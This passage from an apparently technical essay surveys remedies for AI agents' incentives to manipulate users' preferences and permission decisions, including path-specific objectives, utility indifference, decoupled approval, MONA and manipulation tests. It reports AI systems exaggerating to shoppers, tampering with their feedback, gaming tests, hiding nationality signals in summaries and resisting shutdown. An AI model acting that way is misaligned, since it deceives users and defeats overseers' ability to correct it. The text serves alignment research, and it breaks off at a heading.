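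Derek's preferences change as a side effect of his becoming a poet, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on them. Under a broader test from Carroll and colleagues, an objective creates an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. The assistant's objective does create an incentive by that test, and Derek is just as unhappy as he would be if the assistant had gained from the change.

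### Why remedies for reward tampering mostly don't transfer

The fixed model is the only remedy for reward tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans think could be adapted to recommenders. In the usual account, the reward function has a correct setting that the agent can't change. The agent has only an estimate of this setting, and it can gain by corrupting the estimate. Three other proposed designs remove that gain in different ways. One bases the reward function on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently.

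All three rely on *uninformativity*, the assumption that the hidden setting doesn't affect what the agent observes next. A recommender could satisfy this assumption only if its designer deleted all signs of past success from its records, but then it could no longer learn what works. The recommender can also influence which setting is correct, because its recommendations can change users' preferences.

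As an alternative, Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest that a platform could combine several models that each represent one group, such as users, content creators or society at large, and use reinforcement learning for all of them except the users' model. The system could then still plan ahead for the other groups. The suggestion is untested, and a planner serving content creators might still have an incentive to change what users like.

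Their argument shows that the existing remedies rely on an assumption that recommenders violate, but not that every similar remedy would fail. Farquhar and colleagues treat several of these remedies as special cases of a more general method that doesn't rely on the assumption.

### Path-specific objectives

Their method is to train the agent on a *path-specific objective*, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through a chosen protected variable. In simplified notation, the score of an action *a* is

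E[U(*a*, Z(*ā*))],

where Z is the protected variable, *ā* is a default action, Z(*ā*) is the value Z would take after the default action, and U is the agent's total utility. When an action has effects over several steps, the calculation also assumes a policy for the agent's later choices.

This is the same kind of nested "what if" that detects an instrumental control incentive, except that the agent now trains on the result. In the earlier illustration, an ordinary recommender shows political posts because they polarize the user, who then clicks more. With the user's opinions as the protected variable, the scores depend on the default action:

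| Default action | Opinions used in the calculation | Score of apolitical posts | Score of political posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apolitical posts | Moderate | 5 | 4 |
| Political posts | Polarized | 3 | 8 |

The recommender no longer has an incentive to change the user's opinions, whether the default is apolitical or political posts. With political posts as the default, however, it still polarizes the user by showing them those posts. The builder must therefore choose a sensible default as well as remove the incentive.

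The method changes the model that calculates the score by removing every arrow to the protected variable from the agent's action or from anything the action affects. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the missing value. The most principled is to simulate how the variable would develop under a policy that the designer trusts. A designer who can't do that can use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or hold it at its current value. A frozen preference model is a version of this last option. All three remove the incentive as long as the agent's action doesn't affect the value, directly or indirectly.

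An agent trained this way still responds to changes that happen for other reasons. In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective that protects the person's position takes the long path, but it uses the short one if the person has already fallen in. Similarly, Dana's assistant would have no reason to make her like the chain but would book it if she came to like it.

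The agent also takes the short path if it has changed the person's preferences by accident. If Dana's assistant accidentally changed her tastes, it would serve the new ones and do nothing to restore the old ones.

### When removing the incentive is enough

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a recommendation simulation from earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues. Small neural networks recommended ten kinds of article to ten types of user. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and seeing a topic made users more interested in it. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst, which favored networks whose users had become easier to predict.

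The researchers protected the users' interests but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. Over 100 runs, all three ways of filling in the missing value made interests drift less than they did under ordinary training. Accuracy didn't drop noticeably, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training time increased by less than 15%. There seems to be no published test of the method on real users.

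People's interests still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and accurate recommenders caused more because they kept showing people the same topics.

Three terms help to explain when the method is useful and when it is sufficient:

- A variable is *subtle* if it is hard to specify a good reward for it. There may be no defensible ranking of a user's possible political views, for example.
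- It is *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily cause a bad outcome.
- It is *stable* if actions that aren't aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

The method is meant for variables that Farquhar and colleagues call delicate, meaning both subtle and manipulable. It makes the agent safe only if the variable is also stable. They compare a delicate but stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but doesn't break when used as a mallet.

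The simulated users' interests weren't stable, so removing the incentive reduced the drift but didn't stop it. Farquhar and colleagues think political views may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influence from many sources. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, although one counterexample can disprove it. Dana's taste in hotels may be less stable, since she could come to like a chain just by staying at its hotels often.

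Side effects can also follow a consistent direction. Suppose the content a user currently finds most interesting would also radicalize them. A recommender with a path-specific objective would show it because the user likes it now, and the user would become radicalized even though the objective doesn't reward that change.

### What experiments can't measure

To calculate a path-specific score, the builder has to know what would have happened to the protected variable after an action the agent didn't take. If only effects over one step matter, the builder can learn this from experiments. The builder can randomize Dana's hotel, measure how her tastes develop after the default booking, and separately measure how the score depends on the hotel and her tastes.

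With more steps, this generally becomes impossible. Suppose a stay at the chain earns Dana loyalty points that improve her next trip, and also makes her like the chain more. The path-specific score must count the points as if the stay had happened, but let her tastes develop as if it hadn't. No traveler is in both situations, so even a very large experiment can't show how the two would combine in one person. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 proof of this limit. The limit applies whenever a variable affects the score both through the protected variable and by another route. The state of the world after an agent's first action usually affects the score in both ways.

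A simulator can do the calculation because it can run the same simulated person twice with the same random events. The result is as accurate as the simulator. An inaccurate estimate still removes the incentive if the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. A poor simulator of Dana would therefore lead to worse bookings, but it wouldn't give the assistant a reason to change her.

### Penalizing induced shifts

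In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues leave every arrow in place and add terms to the score that make shifting preferences less profitable. The score becomes

engagement by current preferences + *ν*₁ × engagement by initial preferences + *ν*₂ × engagement by natural preferences,

where *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ are weights that the designer chooses. *Natural preferences* are those the user would have developed without the recommender's influence. An item that appeals only to a changed user gets a high score from the current preferences and a low one from the other two.

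Nobody observes natural preferences. The researchers would like to know how preferences would develop in someone who could see all the available content and choose freely, but as a substitute they use a recommender that picks items at random. They train a neural network on records of past recommendations and choices, infer the preferences behind the choices, and simulate how those preferences would develop under a different recommender.

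They tested the method on simulated users who behaved more predictably when they held certain preferences, which gave the recommender a reason to move them there. The table shows average totals over ten steps, with equal weight on all three terms. In these runs, the researchers used the users' true preferences and not estimates:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
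| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but mostly from items that users would originally have disliked. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

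When recommenders were trained and evaluated with the learned model of users, the model still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But it estimated the manipulative, unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.2, about twice the true figure of 3.4.

A builder might instead use a language model to simulate how people change, but the simulated people may change too little. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) measured how much people's topics of interest changed from one day to the next over three months, on a scale from 0 (the same topics) to 1 (no overlap). Real users averaged 0.63, while users in a synthetic dataset averaged 0.17. Daily changes of topic are not the same as changes in deeper preferences, but if the baseline changes too little, the system would be penalized for ordinary changes it didn't cause.

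*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found that two simulated users with identical descriptions can turn into different people when they receive different treatments. Even traits that no treatment should affect, such as race, can change. Part of the difference measured between a recommender and its baseline may therefore come from differences between the simulated people. Adding relevant details to the descriptions reduced the problem.

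*Constructive Alignment*, a recent successor to the penalty, uses a hard limit instead. At each step, it compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. It caps both the difference at any one step and the sum of the differences over time. The baseline might be minimal intervention for one product and a human tutor for another. The paper reports no experiments and leaves the baseline, the distance measure and the caps to the designer. It notes that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide for, say, someone whose preferences already reflect addiction.

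Because the limit compares expected preferences, it could also miss some harm. A system equally likely to push a moderate user to the far left or the far right could leave the user's expected preferences unchanged.

### Shortening the horizon

A builder can avoid estimating preferences by removing later ratings from the objective. In the earlier calculation, shifting Dana's tastes produced a net gain only after 12 days, so an assistant with a 10-day horizon would have no reason to do it. That horizon would also discourage the assistant from trying an unfamiliar hotel to learn whether Dana likes it, if the benefit came more than 10 days later.

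Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify three effects of a shorter horizon. The agent can't learn manipulation that takes more steps than the horizon, and manipulation has less time to make up for the reward it loses, as in Dana's case. But a short horizon also leaves out the later harms of manipulation, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

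Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, provide evidence of this problem. They trained small Llama models to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. One version learned from ratings that a simulated shopper gave right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after the simulated shopper had seen how the purchase turned out. They then tested both versions on 200 people:

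| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The version trained on immediate ratings learned to please people by exaggerating. In one case, it claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a shopper wanted, when neither did. People rated the two versions almost equally when asked right after the conversation.

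This suggests collecting Dana's rating after the trip but crediting it only to the booking for that trip. The assistant would then gain little by exaggerating, and nothing by making her easier to please on later trips.

The assistant could still gain if a single booking changed the user's preferences before she rated it. For example, if the system shows Bob one conspiracy theory and asks for a rating afterwards, influenced Bob gives it 100, whereas natural Bob gives only 10 for being left alone. Waiting for the outcome before asking for a rating helps when the assistant has misled someone about the facts, but it can make matters worse when the assistant has changed what they want.

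A short horizon doesn't prevent side effects either. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-horizon recommender also shifted preferences, though less than the long-horizon one. A company can also reintroduce a long horizon without noticing. If it trains each version of the assistant on single trips but keeps the version with the happiest customers after a year, it selects for anything that makes customers easier to please. Rewarding an overseer's approval, as Farquhar and colleagues do in *MONA*, can recover some long-term planning under a short horizon, but it gives the agent an incentive to influence the overseer.

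### Eight objectives for changing preferences

Each remedy depends on a choice about which preferences should count when a person changes. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight options. The table applies them to Bob, who starts in his natural state and interacts with the system for ten steps.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
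| Real-time | Those he has at that step | Show conspiracy theories | Rewards profitable shifts |
| Final | Those he ends up with | Show conspiracy theories | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial | Those he started with | Leave him alone | Can lock preferences in |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Can still change people, as with Derek |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at that step, with no influence on them allowed | Leave him alone | Rules out helpful influence too |
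| Myopic | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Allows clickbait and limits planning |
| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone must decide what is correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | All those he could come to have | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Bob, whom it seems right to leave alone, has the same numbers as Diana, the tired user who would be glad of a nudge to exercise once she had exercised. An objective that leaves Bob alone therefore doesn't nudge Diana either. The designer could avoid this by choosing different privileged preferences for each of them, but would then have to decide which change is good.

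The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy qualifies only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Doing nothing always qualifies, and *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative. They suggest that if no action is clearly good for every version of the person, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

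Their examples are small and invented, and they assume that the designer knows exactly how preferences change. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product. Booking hotels for Dana probably involves fewer conflicts between her present and future preferences than giving her therapy or choosing her news would. Carroll and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

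## Removing the incentive to secure permission

The permission-seeking assistant slants its requests because it earns points when Dana approves a booking and none when she refuses. Fixing this doesn't require deciding which version of Dana should count. The most direct remedy is to award points for refusals too.

### Paying for a refusal

Stuart Armstrong proposed this remedy in 2010, under the name *utility indifference*, for AI systems that might resist shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyzes it with a simple model. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It gets its normal score if they don't press the button and a fixed score for shutting down if they do. The agent will give up some of its score to stop them from pressing the button if the fixed score is too low, or to make them press it if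 the fixed score is too high.

Dana's refusal corresponds to the button. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the assistant earns 10 points for a completed booking and loses 1 for the effort, so a yes is worth 9. The assistant can word a request to make a yes more or less likely by 20 percentage points.

| Payment for a refusal | Gain from making a yes likelier | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
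| 0 | 1.8 | Strong pull toward a yes |
| 8 | 0.2 | Weak pull toward a yes |
| 9 | 0 | No pull either way |
| 10 | −0.2 | The assistant gains 0.2 by making a refusal likelier |

The compensation has to be more exact when the assistant loses fewer points by manipulating. If slanting a request loses the assistant 0.1 points, any compensation between 8.5 and 9.5 points removes the incentive, but if slanting loses it nothing, the compensation must be exactly 9 points.

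A fixed payment also fails when bookings differ. If one booking is worth 29 to the assistant after effort, a payment of 9 leaves it 20 points better off with a yes. Soares and colleagues therefore analyze a payment that adjusts to what the agent has done:

payment after a no = expected score if the answer is yes − expected score from complying with a no.

The agent receives this extra utility on top of what it gets from complying, so it expects the same total after either answer. Soares and colleagues prove that it won't give up any utility just to change the chance that someone presses the button.

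### Side effects of indifference

The same proof implies that, until the answer arrives, the agent acts exactly as if a refusal were impossible. Suppose Dana would probably approve a hotel worth 10 points to the assistant and almost certainly refuse a luxury package worth 30. An ordinary assistant proposes the hotel, but an indifferent one proposes the package because it expects 30 points whether or not she approves. If the builder compensates the assistant for every refused proposal, the assistant also gains by making more proposals.

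Indifference can even give an agent a reason to provoke refusals. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from watching the toss. It does better by building an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the payment for shutdown rises to 10 and the agent gets 10 either way. Similarly, if half of the hotels turn out to be awkward to book, Dana's assistant could gain by putting her off those.

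An indifferent agent also won't prepare for being refused permission. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for construction machinery and won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop on command. Compensation doesn't ensure that the agent asks for permission, either. Carey found that a naive version of indifference can leave an agent with a reason to avoid situations where someone could switch it off.

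*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses a later variant called *causal indifference*. It scores the agent in two imagined cases, one where the person says yes whatever the agent did and one where the person says no. It then combines the scores with fixed weights, so the agent prepares for both answers but can't change how much each one counts. The agent gains nothing by arranging refusals, because in the imagined yes case the person accepts the awkward hotels too. But it would still propose the luxury package.

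Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to inform the person. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating the user brings the agent a small benefit that doesn't depend on the user's answer, so both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate. Some users then fail to stop the agent when they would have wanted to, and on average they would have been better off if it had shut down. If Dana's assistant scores slightly higher for short messages, indifference won't stop it from leaving out the cancellation terms.

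Carey and Everitt propose a stricter algorithm. The agent maximizes its score using only policies under which the person is sure to object whenever an objection is warranted, the agent always obeys the objection, and the agent never makes stopping it harmful. This would rule out the short message if it led Dana to approve a bad booking. But the builder has to know what is good for Dana to apply the rule directly, and a builder who knew that could just build an assistant to pursue her benefit.

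### Scoring the answer to a neutral request

Indifference makes Dana's answer irrelevant to the score, even when her answer reflects how good the booking is. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a more selective method, the *policy counterfactual*, which scores the agent by what would have happened if it had followed some default policy.

Their example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns 1 point for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband. It loses 1 point if it asks for identification, or if a human, who rarely checks, catches a mistake. Half of the customers are adults, and the robot can judge this from their appearance two-thirds of the time. Going by appearance earns it about 0.5 points per customer, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99, so it gives everyone a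 wristband.

The remedy is to score each drink by whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for identification. The robot then gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands, and it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Asking everyone works well as a scoring standard, but it would be a poor policy because the robot loses a point for each check.

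For Dana's assistant, the default could be a neutral request on a fixed form that states the price, dates and cancellation terms. The assistant may word its message differently, and Dana's actual answer still decides whether the booking goes ahead. But the assistant's score depends on the answer she would have given to the form. Her permission is then the protected variable in a path-specific objective, the method that stops a recommender from gaining by changing a user's opinions.

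The builder has to make the neutral answer depend on what the assistant proposes but not on how it asks, so that the assistant still gains by finding a hotel Dana would approve. Suppose that 60 of every 100 proposals are good, and that Dana would approve 50 of those and none of the bad ones if she saw only the form. With a clear explanation, she would also approve the other ten good ones.

| Message | Chance of a yes | Assistant's usual score | Score using the neutral answer | Dana's benefit |
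| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral form | 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clear explanation | 60% | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Slanted message that always works | 100% | 10 | 5 | −2 |

The assistant gains nothing by slanting its explanation, but it also gains nothing by explaining clearly, which would have been worth 1 point per proposal to Dana. The builder can recover some of that value by adding the most useful facts to the form. The builder also needs a fixed rule that makes the assistant ask, since asking no longer affects the score.

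The builder can't observe Dana's answers to both the plain form of a request and the assistant's own message. The builder could send her the plain form for a random tenth of proposals and train a model to predict her answers, using only her responses to those plain requests. If the model also learned from her answers to the assistant's own messages, the assistant would again have an incentive to slant them.

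A subtler problem is that her answers to the form can change. If the assistant spends weeks getting her used to saying yes, she may approve more of the neutral requests too. An assistant with a long horizon therefore still gains from that preparation, unless its score also uses an estimate of how she would have answered without it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke say the policy counterfactual isn't useful where people want the actual event to control the agent. Dana still controls each booking because her actual answer decides whether it goes ahead, but she loses some influence over what the assistant learns. If she refuses a hotel for a reason the form doesn't mention, the assistant may still be scored as if she had approved it.

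### Judging one action while taking another

These methods suit an assistant scored on completed bookings. If Dana's approval is the training reward, giving the same reward for a no as for a yes would remove the information training is meant to use. In that case, researchers have instead changed which action the approval refers to and how far ahead the agent plans.

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if there were a better move the overseer couldn't appreciate.

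Christiano expected this design to fail less severely than one that pursues a goal. He thought a careless overseer would get a careless agent rather than one that actively worked against the overseer. But he acknowledged that an overseer may rate an action highly without understanding it, and that an agent searching for high ratings could find such actions.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built on this idea to deal with agents that can interfere with their own feedback. One of their examples is a personal assistant that learns to make its user more inclined to give high ratings. In *decoupled approval*, the agent's policy produces two actions at each step, drawn independently. The agent carries out one, and the overseer rates the other, called the query. Only the query's rating changes the policy:

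change in policy = learning rate × observed rating × direction that makes the query more likely.

Suppose the assistant can either book a sensible hotel, which Dana would rate 6, or send her a flattering note, which deserves a 2 but improves her mood enough to raise her next rating by 10. With ordinary approval training, the note gets 12 and beats the hotel. With decoupled approval, the note raises the rating of whichever action she judges next. If the assistant chooses each action half the time, her mood adds an average of 5 points to both ratings. The hotel then averages 11 and the note 7, so the hotel still leads by 4.

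Uesato and colleagues prove that in such cases the policy changes, on average, just as it would with honest ratings. The proof assumes that the interference adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the overseer is judging.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The program stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. The table shows the versions that adjust the policy directly, and compares them with ordinary reinforcement learning:

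| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rewards, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards that the agent couldn't change | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval training that looked only one step ahead. Without decoupling, such agents tampered when they came across the blocks while collecting apples, but didn't seek them out. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that couldn't gain from it. A neural network trained on the true rewards gave the approval, rather than people, so the test didn't include any difficulty people have in judging actions.

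The method's main weakness is what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. For example, a slanted description of a hotel improves Dana's opinion of that hotel but not of the alternatives. So decoupled approval protects against flattery that raises every rating, but it may not protect against a misleading account of the action she is judging.

A builder also can't decouple permission itself, because Dana has to approve the very booking the assistant is about to make. Uesato and colleagues discuss a version in which a supervisor rates a text description of each action before the agent carries it out. Because the rating comes first, the action can't corrupt it, though the agent's description of the action still can.

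### Why MONA leaves the single request untouched

*MONA*, the approval-based training method from Farquhar and colleagues, removes the agent's incentive to prepare Dana for later requests. It uses a one-step horizon, scoring each action only on its immediate reward and the overseer's estimate of its later usefulness. The agent still has an incentive to slant the current request, because a slanted message can still raise that estimate.

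Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very simple tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate high-quality tests.

In the second setting, a model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers designed the task so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. With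 MONA, it got about the best score possible without using nationality.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original team's data that the agent used this trick in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after training with MONA. The MONA agent did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

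Those results used approval calculated from a known good policy. Heath replaced it with approval from a model that had learned from examples to recognize intended and unintended behavior. The best run still showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath blames the low rate on insufficient training, since that run had 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat, so the test provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

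The source of the approval matters as much as the short horizon. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the hidden signals came back. They therefore advise judging a plan by whether it looks good in advance rather than by its actual results.

That advice conflicts with collecting Dana's rating after her trip, which helps expose exaggeration. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge plans in advance and use other methods against deception within a single step. For a travel assistant, a wrong claim about cancellation terms is probably a bigger risk than an elaborate scheme, so collecting the rating after the trip still seems worthwhile.

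They also recommend making each step the largest unit that an overseer can judge accurately. For Dana, a step might be a whole trip, so that the assistant can't win approval for a flight and then use it to justify an expensive hotel. They note that an overseer could hear the agent's explanation before judging an action, but that this can make manipulation within a single step more likely.

### Taking the wording away from the agent

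A builder can limit that manipulation by having a separate component describe the action. In the design proposed by *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a monitor records what the agent has done and what it is about to do, without relying on the agent's own account. The approval screen follows four principles:

- It quotes the user's original instruction word for word.
- It shows the exact action, file and recipient, and checks them again if they change after the review.
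- It combines the action and the relevant history into one statement of the consequence.
- It links that statement to the recorded events behind it and shows where evidence is missing.

For example, a user might ask an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A request to send "report.csv" to the auditor looks harmless, but the new screen would also show that the file contains data from the raw invoice rows. The user would still have to judge whether this breaks the instruction. If Dana's assistant split a block of 20 rooms into four bookings, the fourth request could show that approving it would bring the total to 20 non-refundable rooms.

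Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four screens. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instruction.

| What the screen showed | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The instruction and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
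| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The added benefit of organizing those facts around the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer bad approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad actions with each of the last two screens. The fuller screens took about twice as long to use as the short description, and people found them more demanding, which could matter for someone who approves dozens of actions a day.

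A separate description doesn't change what the assistant gains from a yes. In the earlier example of the late-night message, an accurate description removes the 20 percentage points that came from Dana's false belief but not the 10 from her tiredness, so the gain per request falls from 3 points to 1. The assistant could still gain that point by choosing when to ask, unless the builder also fixed the time.

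Better information can even increase an agent's possible gain from manipulation, because people refuse more requests. In the study, people approved 73% of all actions when shown the short description and 55% when shown the consequence-based screen. If each approval were worth 10 points to the agent, the most it could gain by getting everything approved would rise from 2.7 to 4.5 points per request.

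### Removing the gain or blocking the route

Soares and colleagues argue against relying on restrictions that leave the incentive in place. If a designer penalizes deception, an agent that still gains from it has a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such restrictions to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

Uesato and colleagues' experiment gives the argument some support. They trained a detector that recognized tampering almost perfectly in an agent it hadn't been trained on. When they used it to penalize an agent that could still gain by tampering, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. When they used the same detector with an agent that gained nothing from tampering, the rate fell from 6% to 2%. So restrictions can work well once the incentive is gone, but are less reliable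 as a substitute for removing it.

By that standard, the remedies for permission requests cover different parts of the problem:

| Method | Gain from slanting one request | Gain from preparing Dana over months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal payment for a no | Removed if the payment is exact | Removed if every payment is exact |
| Scoring the neutral answer | Removed | Remains if her answers to the form change |
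| Decoupled approval | Remains if the slant favors the action she is judging | Removed |
| MONA | Remains | Removed |
| Separate description of the action | Reduced | Remains |

In principle, scoring the neutral answer to each request, and counting only that request, would remove both gains. The assistant would then have no reason to explain anything to Dana, so the separate component would have to give her the facts she needs. No one seems to have published a test of this combination. It would probably work better for hotel bookings, where a form can cover most of what matters, than for unusual decisions where Dana needs the assistant's explanation.

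## Testing an agent for manipulation

A trained assistant may still manipulate Dana after its builder has removed the incentive on paper, because the diagram may be missing an arrow or the builder may have estimated Dana's neutral answers badly. Kasirzadeh and Evans give a precise test for whether a recommender has learned to act on an incentive. Let π be its learned policy, and let π′ be the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't affect users' later preferences. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if π and π′ recommend different things in at least one situation.

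### Retraining without the influence

In a simulator, a builder can produce π′ by switching off the rule that changes preferences and training again. In the polarization simulation, a left-wing user's tastes would then stay the same. A recommender trained on such users has no incentive to keep showing them right-wing posts once it has inferred their tastes. If the recommender trained in the original simulation still spends the second quarter of each episode on right-wing posts, it probably does so because of their effect on the user.

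Taken literally, the definition is too strict. An agent fails if even one recommendation differs, and Kasirzadeh and Evans saw small variations whenever they retrained their system. A builder should therefore train several copies in each world and check whether policies differ more between the worlds than within them.

The policies can also differ without any steering. Where tastes can change, a run of clicks may mean the user is developing a new interest, and a recommender that only follows the user would respond to it differently than it would if tastes were fixed. It helps to run both sets of policies on users who can change and compare where those users end up. That comparison also detects side effects, which the definition misses because a recommender that shifts tastes by accident might recommend the same things in both worlds.

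The method also applies to agents that ask permission. The builder trains two copies of Dana's assistant, one with a simulated Dana whose answer depends on the booking but not on the message, and the other with a Dana whose answer can depend on both. If only the second copy learns to leave out the cancellation terms, it learned to do so because leaving them out gets Dana to say yes.

None of this is possible with real people, because nobody can stop experience from affecting people's tastes while an agent trains on them. Kasirzadeh and Evans also note that experiments on real users would raise ethical questions, and they suggest making the simulations more realistic.

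A builder could also use a model of users learned from past records, like the one Carroll and colleagues built in 2022, and train π′ on a copy of the model with the users' preferences frozen. Nobody can directly check the preferences the model infers, but a builder can check how well it predicts users' choices. In the 2022 simulation, poor predictions of choices the model hadn't seen were a good sign that it made wrong assumptions about how people choose. Good predictions are less conclusive, because a new recommender may lead users into situations that the old records don't cover.

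### Three versions of one request

Permission is easier to test on people, because the effect appears as soon as they answer. Suppose a builder recruits managers like Dana and divides them at random into three arms, each of which judges 200 requests:

- One arm sees the assistant's own request, with the wording and timing that the assistant chose.
- Another sees a neutral description on a fixed form, sent at a fixed time.
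- The last gets full information from sources other than the assistant, and enough time to read it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant's requests get a yes 80% of the time and the neutral ones 60%. The standard error of the 20-point difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about 11 to 29 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a clear explanation can also raise approvals, and the fully informed arm helps to tell the two apart:

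| Assistant's request | Neutral form | Full information | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | The assistant supplied useful facts that the form left out |
| 80% | 60% | 60% | The assistant slanted its requests |
| 80% | 60% | 40% | The form leaves out bad news too, and the assistant adds a slant of its own |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | Neither version explains the good bookings well |

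Approval rates can match even when the assistant's messages lead people to approve bad proposals. Suppose that 60 of every 100 proposals are good and that informed reviewers approve exactly those, for an average benefit of +6. If reviewers who see the assistant's messages approve 40 good proposals and 20 bad ones, the approval rate is still 60%, but the average benefit is 0. A better test uses the same 200 proposals in every arm, with different reviewers, and counts the proposals that people approve based on the assistant's message but refuse when fully informed.

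The standard error above assumes the answers are independent. If 20 reviewers per arm judge ten requests each, and answers from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises to about 6.2 points. Even with independent answers, an observed approval rate of 60% in both arms is consistent with a true difference of almost 10 points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to 2 points would take about 4,600 requests per arm.

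The comparison depends on how neutral the neutral form is. In their study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues compared chatbots with information cards that also favored one side, so their results measure the effect of conversation beyond that of one-sided information. They also asked participants to give up part of a bonus, so that their answers put money at stake. Reviewers of Dana's bookings need something at stake too, or they may approve too easily.

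The assistant chose the proposals in all three arms, so the test could miss manipulation in how it chose them. The assistant may have split a large booking into smaller ones, for example, so the informed reviewers should also see any related bookings.

### Weeks with the agent or without it

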